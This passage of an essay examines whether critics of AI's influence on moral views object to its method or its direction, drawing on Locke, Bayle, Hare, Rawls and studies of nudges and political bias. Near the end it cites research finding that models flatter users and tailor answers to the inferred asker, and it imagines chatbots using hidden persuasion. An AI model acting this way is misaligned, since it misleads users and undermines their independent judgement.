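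This view, conservatism about value, gives critics of change an answer that Bostrom and Ord don't consider. In his earlier paper, Nebel uses it to argue that status quo bias, in his wider sense, can be rational. An opponent of higher intelligence could say that either a rise or a fall in intelligence would damage our existing ways of life. She need not think the present level is best, only that something in those ways of life is worth keeping. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because her reason may be weaker than the reasons for the change.

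Some philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples support his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who care only about good outcomes can explain many of these examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. An old statue's history may make it worth more than a better-looking replacement. O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), tries to remove this complication by comparing two histories. In one, a valuable thing exists until a certain moment and is then destroyed. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts from then on. The thing exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to mind the destruction itself. People who share Cohen's attitude may well have this preference, but the case is so abstract that it's hard to know how far to trust it.

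### Are a society's values like statues?

Danaher extends Cohen's view to a society's whole set of values. His premise is that we ought to keep our current set even if a future set might be superior. He says he is assuming this and leaves its defence to others. Whether the premise is plausible depends on what a "value" is.

A value can be a belief about what is good or right, such as the belief that a daughter has duties to her mother whatever has passed between them. Someone can stay loyal to a dog while admitting that another dog is better, but no one can go on holding a belief out of loyalty after admitting that it is false. A daughter who became convinced that she had no such duties would no longer have the belief to preserve. When a truer belief replaces a false one, the fact that people used to hold the false one doesn't seem to be a reason to regret the change. Cohen's principle therefore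 does not protect moral beliefs as such. People who deny that moral beliefs can be true or false will find this argument less convincing, because on their view values look more like attachments, and people can be loyal to those.

A value can also be a practice, such as visiting one's mother on Sundays or nursing her when she is ill. Nebel says that Cohen's principle can cover practices and traditions. If people stopped believing in duties to parents, many of these practices would probably disappear, so a conservative has an indirect reason to worry about losing the belief. But the principle covers only practices that are valuable. Nebel notes that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice or harm, and then a conservative has nothing to cherish. A critic therefore has to show that the duty to parents does good before she can appeal to its existence, but she and her opponents disagree about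 whether it does.

Other forms of conservatism support much the same conclusion. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks our reason to preserve a valuable thing comes from the fact that we value it. People value their mothers and their Sunday visits, but they only occasionally value their own beliefs about them. Nebel prefers to base the reason on what is good for the thing itself. He thinks ending can be bad for a friendship, and one might say the same of a tradition, but it would be strange to say that things had gone badly for a belief.

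Cohen's principle also works poorly for changes that have already happened. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, takes undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want the old college back, but his principle protects whatever valuable thing exists now. If chatbots changed a country's customs last year, people following the principle would have to preserve the new ones.

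Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, avoids this by starting from attachment. People put time and attention into the things that make up their lives, and losing those things hurts. The attachment outlasts the thing and fades gradually, so there can be a reason to restore something soon after its loss but little reason to do so much later. Quigley thinks the disposition is worth having because someone who is always ready to trade what she has for something better will probably never be content. He adds that people can overdo it, as when someone tolerates too many faults in a spouse.

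For moral values, this account supports slow change more than no change. Losing a custom over 60 years hurts fewer people than losing it over five, because most people who grew up with it keep it for life and their grandchildren never become attached to it. The account can also support reformers. Quigley says that a person who has spent years designing a dream house has some reason to want that very house, though it has never existed. A campaigner who has worked for decades toward a kinder society could claim the same kind of attachment to it.

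The best candidate for conservation may be the practice by which people form moral views, working out for themselves and with one another what they owe. Danaher argues that personal achievement is among the things our present way of life makes valuable, and that it depends on the right sort of link between what a person does and the result. Software that does the work can break that link, and people who rely on it may lose the ability to do the work themselves. He was not writing about moral advice, but his argument applies to the user who told Claude "you're better at the moral math". Even if Claude's verdicts were slightly better than hers, a conservative about value could want people to keep reasoning for themselves. That is not a reason to defend the present answers, because if people keep reasoning about their parents, support for cutting them off may end up at 30 percent or at 70.

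Conservatives about value need not oppose technology. Danaher concludes that biomedical enhancement could help people keep up with machines and so preserve the value they find in work and self-government. By the same reasoning, a conservative might welcome a chatbot that asked users questions and let them reach their own conclusions.

### Is conservatism about value a bias with a theory attached?

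*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post by a utilitarian, replies that Cohen has turned status quo bias into a principle. We would expect that bias to make Cohen's examples persuasive even if his principle were false, so their persuasiveness is only weak evidence for the principle.

This weakens Cohen's case more than it would if he had a strong independent argument. Nebel agrees with him that we should care about valuable things and not merely the amount of value in them, but finds that Cohen's principle doesn't follow. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of hers that is equally precious. You could care about each dress for its own sake and still have little to regret. Cohen's case therefore rests largely on intuition, and people have conservative feelings about things that hardly deserve them. When Coca-Cola replaced its formula in 1985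 with one that had done much better in blind tastings, customers protested until the old drink came back. Nebel doubts that the original Coke was valuable for its own sake. Still, like other findings of bias, this weakens the evidence for the principle without showing that it is false, and few parents who refuse to exchange their child for a slightly happier one will put their refusal down to bias.

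The post also presents conservatives with a dilemma about how long a loss counts. If replacing something is bad only at the moment of replacement, a large enough gain will justify it. With a penalty of 1,000 units, parents should exchange their child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. If the loss counts for as long as the original would have lasted, a long series of replacements, each happier than the last, could end in a utopia that is worse than the starting point. A commenter replies that sensible conservatives claimed only that a marginal gain was not enough to outweigh a loss, not that no gain could be. In the utopia example, an immortal person dies to make way for the first replacement. The commenter also rejects the utopia, because an immortal's whole life could contain far more happiness than any of the short lives that follow.

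His second answer doesn't help with moral practices, which don't have lives that go well or badly in that sense. Suppose a society reforms ten of its practices, and each reform makes life better by one unit a year. If the loss of each old practice counts as two units a year for as long as the practice would have lasted, the ten reforms leave the society ten units a year worse off. Anyone who thinks that moral progress has ever happened gradually should find this hard to accept. If each loss instead counts once, as ten units, every reform that lasts more than ten years is worth making.

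Counted this way, the loss resembles a transition cost, except that careful planning can't remove it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without a single accident or confused driver. Many people would say that Parliament would then have no reason to keep driving on the left. If the genie offered to replace Sunday visits to parents with a slightly better custom just as smoothly, a conservative about value could still refuse. Her conservatism would not justify refusing if the new custom were much better, or if the old one did harm.

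## Would the objection stand if AI pushed the critic's own view?

A conservative about value who refuses a slightly better custom from a genie should also refuse a slightly better custom from 1950, because reviving it would also replace something people cherish today. Yet many people who complain that AI unsettles existing morals would probably welcome the custom from 1950. If so, their real complaint is about which morals AI promotes.

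In the symmetry check, the critic imagines the same influence, with the same method, speed and company behind it, pushing the opposite moral view. In this version, Claude tells the daughter that she owes her mother a visit, just as confidently and after an equally short exchange. If the critic objects to machines handing down moral verdicts, she should object as strongly as before.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test varies the rate of moral change. The traditionalist passes it because he would prefer support for cutting off parents to rise more slowly than its present one point a year. For the symmetry check, he imagines AI that moves opinion two points a year in his direction, so that after ten years support has fallen from 40 percent to 20 instead of rising to 60. If he says that AI changes morals too fast but would welcome this rapid return to older norms, he doesn't mind speed as such,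 though he may have another good objection.

A critic can also do well on the symmetry check but badly on the reversal test. If she rejects both faster and slower change, she still has to defend the present rate, but she isn't favouring her own side if she objects just as firmly whichever moral view is spreading. Zuckerman seems to pass the symmetry check, since he objects to AI's influence on people's values even though those values are closer to his own than to Musk's.

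Because support is already rising, AI would have to push harder to make it fall at a given speed than to make it rise at that speed. If support is at 40 percent and rising by one point a year, a chatbot that doubles the rate adds one point a year. An equally strong push the other way would keep support at 40 percent, and a chatbot would have to push three times as hard to make it fall by two points a year. A critic who thinks families and courts can't keep up with rapid change should compare a rise of two points a year with a fall of two, while one who worries about how hard AI presses on people should compare equal pushes. If the traditionalist doesn't mind a chatbot that stops opinion from changing, we learn nothing about his attitude to rapid change.

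### Eight cases

Most critics have more than one complaint, so it helps to vary several features and see which ones change the answer. The grid below varies whether AI pushes toward or away from the critic's own view, whether opinion moves by half a point or two points a year, and whether the chatbots come from many developers or one. Three invented critics, Alice, Bruno and Carl (the traditionalist), rate how strongly they object to each case, from 0 (no objection) to 10 (strongest objection).

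| Direction | Speed | Developers | Alice | Bruno | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the critic's view | Slow | Many | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toward the critic's view | Slow | One | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Toward the critic's view | Fast | Many | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Toward the critic's view | Fast | One | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Away from the critic's view | Slow | Many | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Away from the critic's view | Slow | One | 8 | 8 | 3 |
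| Away from the critic's view | Fast | Many | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Away from the critic's view | Fast | One | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three give the last case a 9. If someone asked them only about a single powerful company whose chatbot was rapidly undermining their morals, they would seem to agree with each other.

The effect of direction is a critic's average rating for the four "away" cases minus their average for the four "toward" cases. For Alice this is 8 − 1 = 7. The effect of speed is the average for the fast cases minus the average for the slow ones, and the effect of concentration is the average for cases with one developer minus the average for cases with many.

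| Effect | Alice | Bruno | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Concentration | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Alice objects almost entirely to the direction in which AI pushes people's moral views, while Bruno objects to that influence being concentrated in one developer. He would object to a single developer that took his side nearly as much as to one that opposed him.

Carl's averages are misleading because speed raises his rating by 6 points when AI pushes away from his view but makes no difference when AI pushes toward it. The average speed effect of 3 wrongly suggests a moderate concern about speed in general. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another, and here its size is 6 − 0 = 6.

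An interaction doesn't necessarily show hypocrisy. People fear a disease more when it spreads fast, but they don't mind a cure spreading fast. Carl may likewise think that a moral mistake does more damage when it spreads quickly, because families have less time to notice the harm. This view is sensible, but it makes his complaint about speed depend on his complaint about direction, so if he is wrong about duties to parents, he has no reason left to worry about speed.

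The scale can also create or hide an interaction. A critic who gives 9 to slow influence against her view has only one point left to add for speed, however much she cares about it. The effect sizes depend on the cases chosen. If "fast" meant 20 points a year, Alice's ratings might show that she cares about speed.

A person who sees all eight cases together may also notice the pattern and make her answers more consistent. A researcher can avoid this by showing each case to a different random group, as experiments on double standards often do. But this gives only group averages, and a mix of people like Alice and people like Bruno could produce the same averages as a group whose members all care moderately about everything.

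### Enthusiasts and traditional morality

The same check applies to people who welcome AI moral influence. An enthusiast may say that patient, well-informed chatbots help people reason their way to better morals. The check is to ask whether she would also welcome equally effective chatbots that argued for obedience to parents, sexual restraint and regular worship. If so, she values the reasoning, but if the idea appals her, she probably welcomed AI influence because she expected it to bring other people round to her own views.

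She might answer that the two kinds of chatbot could never be equally effective, because better arguments win in the end. The experiments so far give her little support. The two versions of GPT-4o in *Morally Programmed LLMs* moved people by similar amounts toward opposite kinds of ethics. When chatbots are equally persuasive in both directions, a shift toward the enthusiast's morals is no evidence of moral progress. Suppose a chatbot changes 30 percent of minds when it argues for a true view and 10 percent when it argues for a false one. Someone who is 50 percent confident in a view should become 75 percent confident after learning that the chatbot convinced a randomly chosen listener of it. If the chatbot changes 30 percent of minds in both cases, that person's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

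Someone who wants AI to promote particular values can avoid this problem by saying openly which ones. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, equally oppose training AI to share the values of a devout religious traditionalist, a Silicon Valley techno-optimist or a "degrowth environmentalist". They want every AI system to meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, above which it may adapt to its users' values.

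Kazeev and Phan's proposal seems fair to both sides of the daughter's quarrel with her mother. They count individualism against collectivism among the disputes that no outside benchmark can settle, and they call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age incompetent. On other questions, their minimum rules out less than they suggest. They say it keeps AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But they also say that gender roles have no outside benchmark, and a chatbot could urge a wife to obey her husband without stating a falsehood or breaking a law. To rule that out, they would also have to judge that such obedience is bad for her, which is a judgement about content, even if many readers would share it.

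### When the critic thinks one side is right

Carl may find this test perverse. He believes that daughters owe their mothers something, so he thinks a chatbot that denies it is spreading a falsehood. Nobody expects a doctor to object equally to true and false advice about medicines, and Carl may see no reason why he should object equally to true and false advice about what daughters owe their mothers.

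A critic who thinks a moral view is true can reasonably object only to AI that argues against it. But then he is objecting to the content of the advice, so he has to give reasons to believe in duties to parents and answer people who deny them. Complaints about speed or method can't support this objection. He will also lose some allies, since Bruno would join a campaign against one dominant developer but has no reason to join one for duties to parents.

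Carl goes further if he claims that AI may use methods on behalf of the truth that it may not use on behalf of error, such as hidden persuasion. Europeans had a similar argument about religious force in the seventeenth century. Catholics in Louis XIV's France justified the forced conversion of Protestants with a parable in which a master tells his servant to compel reluctant guests to come in. *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration* (Solère, 2016) reconstructs the reply that the Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle made in 1686. Suppose God did order Christians to convert others by force, to protect and enlarge the true Church. Every sect believes that it is the true Church, so every sect will take the order as addressed to itself. They will all persecute one another, and the true Church will suffer along with the rest and could even be destroyed by an order meant to protect it.

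Bayle argued that a sincere heretic would have the same duty to persecute as a sincere believer in the truth. An opponent could object that God gave the order only to the true Church, so heretics who act on it are usurping a right they don't have. Bayle answered that people must follow their consciences even when their consciences are mistaken, because someone who ignores what he believes to be God's command shows contempt for God, whether or not God gave it. In *On Tolerance*, he predicted that "each person will say he is persecuted unjustly and will persecute others justly".

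A secular critic can accept the practical point without the premise about conscience. Developers can only act on what they believe to be true, so if a rule lets them promote true moral views by hidden persuasion, every developer who is confident in their views will do so, including those who are wrong.

John Locke made a similar argument in the same years. Goldie (2010), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, calls it the "Alpine argument", because what counted as orthodox depended on which side of the Alps one stood. "Every prince is orthodox to himself," Locke wrote, so a Protestant who gives rulers the power to enforce the truth also gives Catholic rulers the power to use force against Protestants in France. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, objected that he had defended force only on behalf of the true religion. In a passage reprinted in *Locke on Toleration*, he accused Locke of altering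 the question by bringing in every magistrate who believes his own religion to be true. Proast was right that a rule to enforce the true religion is worded differently from a rule to enforce the religion one believes to be true. But he gave mistaken magistrates no way to tell that they were following only the second.

Locke's argument appeals to prudence, so its strength depends on who has power. Suppose ten developers can each win over a million people by hidden persuasion, and three of them share Carl's view. Under a rule that lets them all promote what they believe, his side gains three million people and loses seven million. Even if he is certain that he is right, he should want a ban. If seven of the ten shared his view, the same reasoning would favour allowing the persuasion, unless he expected his side to lose its lead.

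Locke thought that everyone was entitled "to admonish, exhort, convince another of error", but he objected to force, partly because punishment can't produce genuine belief. Proast replied that most people inherit their beliefs and never examine them, so punishment can jolt them into thinking. Someone could defend a pushy chatbot in the same way. But a jolt can be used for any doctrine, true or false, which makes it dangerous to permit.

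Chatbots fall somewhere between Locke's neighbour and Proast's magistrate. They punish nobody, and a user can ignore them. When they give reasons the user can examine, they do roughly what Locke allowed. But to the extent that people follow recommendations given without reasons, as they did in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, Bayle's argument applies to chatbots too.

### Rules that hold whoever benefits

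Carl has no prudential reason to accept limits when the powerful agree with him. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare looked for a reason in the meaning of "ought". He argued that anyone who says a person ought to do something must make the same judgement about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he must also accept that C ought to imprison him, and he probably can't say that honestly.

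By the same reasoning, a developer who says it ought to win people over by hidden persuasion must accept that a rival ought to do the same to the developer's own staff and their children. Carl will reply that the cases differ because his view is true and the rival's is false. The form of Hare's requirement allows this reply. A moral rule may not make exceptions for named individuals, but it may be as specific as anyone likes. The rule "Chatbots may use hidden persuasion only in support of duties to parents" is therefore allowed, since it names nobody.

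Hare would then ask whether Carl accepts the rule for the case in which he is the daughter. Carl may sincerely say that if he were so wrong about his own mother, he would want someone to correct him by any means. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare allowed that a "fanatic" could escape the argument by putting an ideal above his own interests. He later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences, which a person must weigh equally with everyone else's preferences of the same strength. Many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" could commit anyone to this. Carl would also deny that his duty to his mother is a preference. So Hare's argument works better against people who want an exception for their own benefit than against people who want one for views they believe are true.

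John Rawls blocked such exceptions by taking away the knowledge people would need to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains his thought experiment, in which people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own wealth, race or religion, or even what they value in life.

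Rawls designed the veil for choosing principles of justice, so using it to choose rules for chatbots extends his idea. Behind the veil, Carl wouldn't know whether he believed in duties to parents, or whether the most powerful developer did. He would have little reason to permit hidden persuasion, since it might be used against whatever he turned out to believe. He would also have a reason to forbid it. Rawls assumes that people behind the veil care about being able to form and revise their own ideas of a good life, and hidden persuasion interferes with that whichever view it promotes.

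The answer depends on how much the veil hides. In some utilitarian versions, the person choosing knows what everybody wants but not who he is. If 40 percent of people support cutting off parents, he has a 60 percent chance of being someone who rejects it. If both camps care equally and he wants to satisfy as many people as possible, he should let AI defend the duty to parents until support for cutting them off passes 50 percent, and then let AI attack that duty. This rule would follow the status quo. Rawls hides the state of opinion too, because he wants principles that can be used to criticise existing desires, which may have formed under unjust institutions.

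Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel objected that nobody can choose moral principles without knowing what they live for. One answer is that people need security and liberty for almost any purpose, so they can choose these without knowing their own purposes. This answer works for rules about method, such as a rule that chatbots must reveal any instruction to promote a moral view, but not for the question of what a daughter owes her mother, because the veil of ignorance hides the convictions she would need to answer it.

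### Is an even-handed rule a moral position?

Carl could refuse to go behind the veil. He might say that anyone who sets aside her duty to her mother while deciding how chatbots should talk about it is already treating that duty as one lifestyle among many. Some communities value obedience and shared belief above independent judgement, and a rule that protects independent judgement conflicts with their values.

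He would be right that the rule isn't neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the ideal of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. A moderate answer also takes a position, and silence tends to favour the stronger side. Even a plain fact can seem partisan. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot how much of a budget should go to schools, and it replies that the current share is 30 percent. The user may take this as an endorsement of that figure.

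Fisher and colleagues don't give up on neutrality, because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz observed, it can be a matter of degree. A ban on hidden persuasion conflicts with the view that having the right belief matters more than how someone came to hold it. But the ban is neutral between Carl and the daughter, who can both accept it because neither wants the other's allies to steer them in secret. Its defenders should argue openly for it as a moral position. It requires agreement on much less than a rule that lets chatbots promote duties to parents.

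Anyone applying this test should also check where the rule makes exceptions. Locke argued for tolerating Muslims, Jews and pagans but not atheists, because he thought people who didn't fear divine punishment had no motive to keep their promises. He believed any society needed this exception for people to live together, though an atheist would have seen it as a Christian doctrine about who can be trusted.

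Developers already run a partial symmetry check on their models. *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) describes a tool that gives a chatbot paired prompts from opposing political sides and compares the replies. A model scores badly if it writes at length for one position and offers a single sentence for the other. Anthropic reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. These scores measure how fairly a model treats people who come to it with opposing views, so they don't show which way it leans when a daughter with no settled view asks what she owes her mother. Two equally thorough replies may also differ in how persuasive they are. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

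### Differences that can justify unequal treatment

Two AI systems that push opposite views may also differ in other ways, and a critic can fairly treat them differently for those reasons. She should be ready to accept the same reasons when they favour her opponents.

Harm is the clearest case. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and the World Health Organization on the damage this punishment does to children's development and mental health. A critic who objects to chatbots that recommend hitting children, but not to chatbots that advise against it, can point to evidence that doesn't depend on her view of parental authority. Carl must accept the same kind of evidence against his own side, including any injuries to daughters who returned to violent mothers because chatbots stressed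 duty.

Some advice is also harder to undo. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists, among values for AI models, a preference for reversible outcomes over irreversible ones of similar or lesser severity. A daughter who visits her mother can stop visiting next month, but if she breaks off contact, her mother may die before the daughter changes her mind. This is a reason to be warier of a chatbot that urges a break than of one that urges a visit, at least when the mother is harmless. If the mother is violent, the visit may cause the irreversible harm.

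Consent can also matter. Carl can accept a church's chatbot that encourages a woman to honour her mother, because she asked for that help, and still object to a general-purpose chatbot that pushes a woman away from her family when she asked only whether she is selfish. To complete the check, he should imagine a woman who asks a support group's chatbot to help her leave her family. If consent is his reason, he should accept that chatbot too.

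### The lean a model already has

A critic may also treat two systems differently because chatbots already favour one side. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as unions and free healthcare, and had three AI judges score the values in their answers. Liberal traits averaged 16.4 out of 20 and conservative ones 9.34. Respect for tradition scored 7.12. On an overall scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

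Where the judges placed the centre explains part of this. When Khetan and Khetan gave them a deliberately balanced answer, they scored it 15.5 points left of centre. Measured from that point, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. Grok's lean then no longer looks smaller than the others', though a single balanced answer is a rough way to find the centre.

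The lean also depends on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three sets of political questions and varied only how the asker described themselves. From 30,990 responses, they conclude that standard tests partly measure how models accommodate the tester's apparent identity. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger models tend toward the libertarian left by default, but warns against taking this as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

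A model's political lean may be a poor guide to its advice about mothers. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research in which models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user was on. It also cites findings that models often disagreed with one another about everyday dilemmas. In the daughter's case, the bias that matters most may be toward whoever is typing, and the mother could get just as much sympathy if she asked first.

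Suppose Carl is nevertheless right that existing chatbots add one point a year to support for cutting off parents. A new traditionalist chatbot that took one point off would cancel their effect, and another permissive one could double it. He could then welcome the first and oppose the second because he wants balance, even though their effects are equally large. But if the traditionalist chatbot took two points off, the combined influence would be one point a year in his favour, and if he wanted balance, he would ask its makers to tone it down.

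## Do people judge a method of influence by whether they like its direction?

Many real people seem to be somewhat like Alice, the imaginary person who objects almost entirely to the direction of AI's influence. The best evidence comes from research on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is arranged, without banning anything or changing what the options cost. For example, an employer can nudge its staff to save by enrolling them all in a pension plan and letting them opt out. When David Cameron's government took up nudging in Britain, most of the complaints came from the left, and the Guardian ran a headline warning of mind control. Barack Obama's administration drew complaints mainly from the right when it set up a similar team, and a Fox News commentator spoke of "propaganda and mind control".

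In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) ran four experiments to test their suspicion that people on both sides were judging these interventions by their aims or by who was using them.

### The same nudge for the left and the right

In the first experiment, 462 American adults read about five nudges, such as automatic enrolment and telling people how others behave in the same situation. Four of the five came with a political example. Two examples had liberal aims (getting poor people to claim food stamps, and pupils to take classes on safe sex). The other two had conservative aims (getting rich people to claim capital gains tax breaks, and pupils to take classes on intelligent design, the idea that a designer shaped living things). The researchers randomly matched the examples to the nudges. They asked participants to set aside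 the examples and judge each nudge "as a general approach to public policy". Participants rated how far they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

The example's politics still affected participants' ratings. Very liberal participants rated a nudge 0.62 standard deviations higher when its example was liberal than when it was conservative. Very conservative participants rated it 0.26 standard deviations higher when the example was conservative. The table gives each group's estimated shift toward its own side in all four experiments.

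| Participants | What differed | Very liberal | Very conservative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | The aim | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | The president | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior officials | The aim | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 mayors | The aim | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

The first row doesn't show that liberals are more biased than conservatives. The researchers fitted a straight line across a seven-point scale of political views, and the middle of that line is 0.18 on the liberal side. So moderates also preferred nudges with liberal examples, perhaps because food stamps are more popular than tax breaks for the rich. Both ends of the line are 0.44 from the middle, but those distances would be equal for any straight line, so they don't show that the two sides are equally biased either.

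Participants could defend themselves by saying that an example is evidence of how governments will use a tool. Someone who learns that nudges can fill classes on intelligent design may reasonably trust nudges less. The second experiment makes this defence harder, because everyone read about the same nudge in the same law, which encouraged companies to enrol workers in pension plans automatically. Some participants read that the Bush administration had enforced the law and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. Liberals still thought better of automatic enrolment in general when they had read about Obama, and conservatives when they had read about Bush.

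This result is fragile, however. The researchers excluded 73 people who already knew of the law, and including them would have raised the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12. They had a decent reason, since one line about a president is unlikely to sway someone who knows the law's history, but a strong effect would have stayed significant even with those people included.

The results for officials and mayors give no reason to think that experience in government protects people from the bias, even though people who choose tools as part of their job might be expected to separate a tool from its uses. The evidence is fair for officials but thin for mayors. The estimates for these two groups are the largest in the table, but they also come from the smallest samples, where estimates vary most by chance. The researchers also used one-tailed tests for both groups, which count only results in the predicted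 direction and so make a low p-value easier to reach.

Some participants in the first two experiments read about nudges with no political aim or president attached. Whether they leaned left or right had no detectable connection with how they rated nudging itself (the correlations were 0.00 and −0.06).

People's principles also had some influence. In the first experiment, Tannenbaum and colleagues measured libertarianism, for instance by asking whether it is the government's business to protect people from themselves. When a nudge came without a political example, more libertarian participants liked it less, with a correlation of −0.22. With a political example, the correlation shrank to −0.10, which suggests that people can sincerely hold a principle and still apply it less consistently when they have a particular cause in mind. In that case, the correlation between liking the aim and liking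 the nudge was 0.30, about three times as strong as the correlation with libertarianism. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

The shifts in the table compare one side's version with the other's, so we can't tell from them whether people were too harsh on nudges that favored their opponents or too lenient on nudges that favored their own side. If leniency explains most of the shift, people who welcome AI moral influence should be as worried by these experiments as people who object to it.

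No direct replication of the four experiments appears to exist. Transparent Replications' *Report #4* repeated two related studies from a 2020 paper by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, and all five findings held up. People were less willing to support nudges, such as reminders, for court dates than for other appointments. They also thought that people who missed court were more likely to have done so on purpose. That belief could justify the difference, since a reminder does little for someone who intends to stay away. Support for a method can therefore depend on its aim without any partisan bias.

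People also care about the method. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* reports that people see influence that engages their reasoning as less improper than influence that bypasses it. This was true of both nudges toward healthy food and advice about voting. A critic who objects to hidden moral influence from a chatbot may well be sincerely objecting to the method.

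### When a fair procedure gives the wrong answer

In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) studied something closer to the daughter's quarrel with her mother than pension plans and tax breaks are. They asked about 1,000 Americans how society should settle moral disagreements. The options included democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a long time. Respondents generally liked these procedures, and liked them more in an imagined future society of wise and well-meaning people. On average, they still favoured a procedure if its result went against their own view of abortion, but less strongly.

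Most respondents also expected the procedures to produce results a little closer to their own views. Those who expected this more strongly tended to approve of the procedures more, though the correlations were all below 0.5. Part of their support for democracy or debate may therefore have come from expecting the results to favor their views.

In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make this support collapse. It fell when the question specified that the procedure would reach the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion. It also fell when the people deciding had different political or moral views from the respondent's, and when the question mentioned that people have flaws. Reminding respondents to answer truthfully made little difference. The paper charts the results but gives no figures for the size of the drops.

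It is reasonable to trust a procedure somewhat less after it contradicts your view. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is 90 percent sure of her view on abortion and 50 percent sure that a procedure is good. Good procedures find the right answer 80 percent of the time, and bad ones 50 percent. If the procedure contradicts her, her confidence that it is good should fall from 50 percent to about 34. If she were only 60 percent sure of her view, it should fall to about 47. So she is not necessarily biased if she trusts the procedure much less after it contradicts her, but she has to justify being so sure of her view on abortion.

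The first survey had asked about a future society in which everyone was much smarter than today's smartest people, considered every perspective and wanted the best solution. The biggest change in the follow-up was to give these qualities to AI systems that made all the decisions, and support was much lower. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe say that the only difference between the scenarios was whether humans or AIs decided. But people in the AI scenario had also lost the power to govern themselves, which the society of wise people still had. Respondents may have objected more to this loss than to the moral judgement of machines. The comparison is also between respondents to two separate surveys, not between people randomly assigned to the scenarios from the same pool. A chatbot that advises the daughter and leaves the decision to her might meet less resistance.

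### Chatbots on the other side

People who dislike being influenced by AI sometimes object to the method and sometimes to the direction. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others wanted AI to be neutral, but one of them complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. If a company changed its chatbot's answers to satisfy one of these two people, the other would probably find it less neutral.

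Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured objections to persuasion separately from objections to AI. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that wanted to talk to them about that issue. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform them or to change their mind. The table shows how much persuasion and AI each changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

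| Rating | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Threatens my freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Would avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |

Persuasion and the use of AI each made the campaign less acceptable by about the same amount, but apparently for different reasons. Persuasion felt much more like a threat to freedom, while the use of AI had the larger effect on agreement that this "is not how campaigns should operate". People also objected to chatbots that only offered information, so their objection to AI was not only an objection to persuasion. In Britain, the two effects partly overlapped, and using a chatbot reduced acceptability less when the campaign was already trying to persuade people. AI made no clear difference to whether people would take part in the conversation.

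The penalty of about 0.6 points fits the view of critics like Maginnis, who object to machines giving moral counsel at all. It fits equally well with an objection only to machines that argue for the other side, because every participant read that the campaign's position was different from their own. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch leave open whether the penalties would appear if the campaign agreed with the participant. In their American data, participants with warmer feelings toward people who held opposing opinions penalised AI less on acceptability and three other measures. This hints that the penalties might shrink if the campaign agreed with the participant, since feelings about opponents would not obviously matter if people objected only to machines. The hint is weak, because the British data showed no such link.

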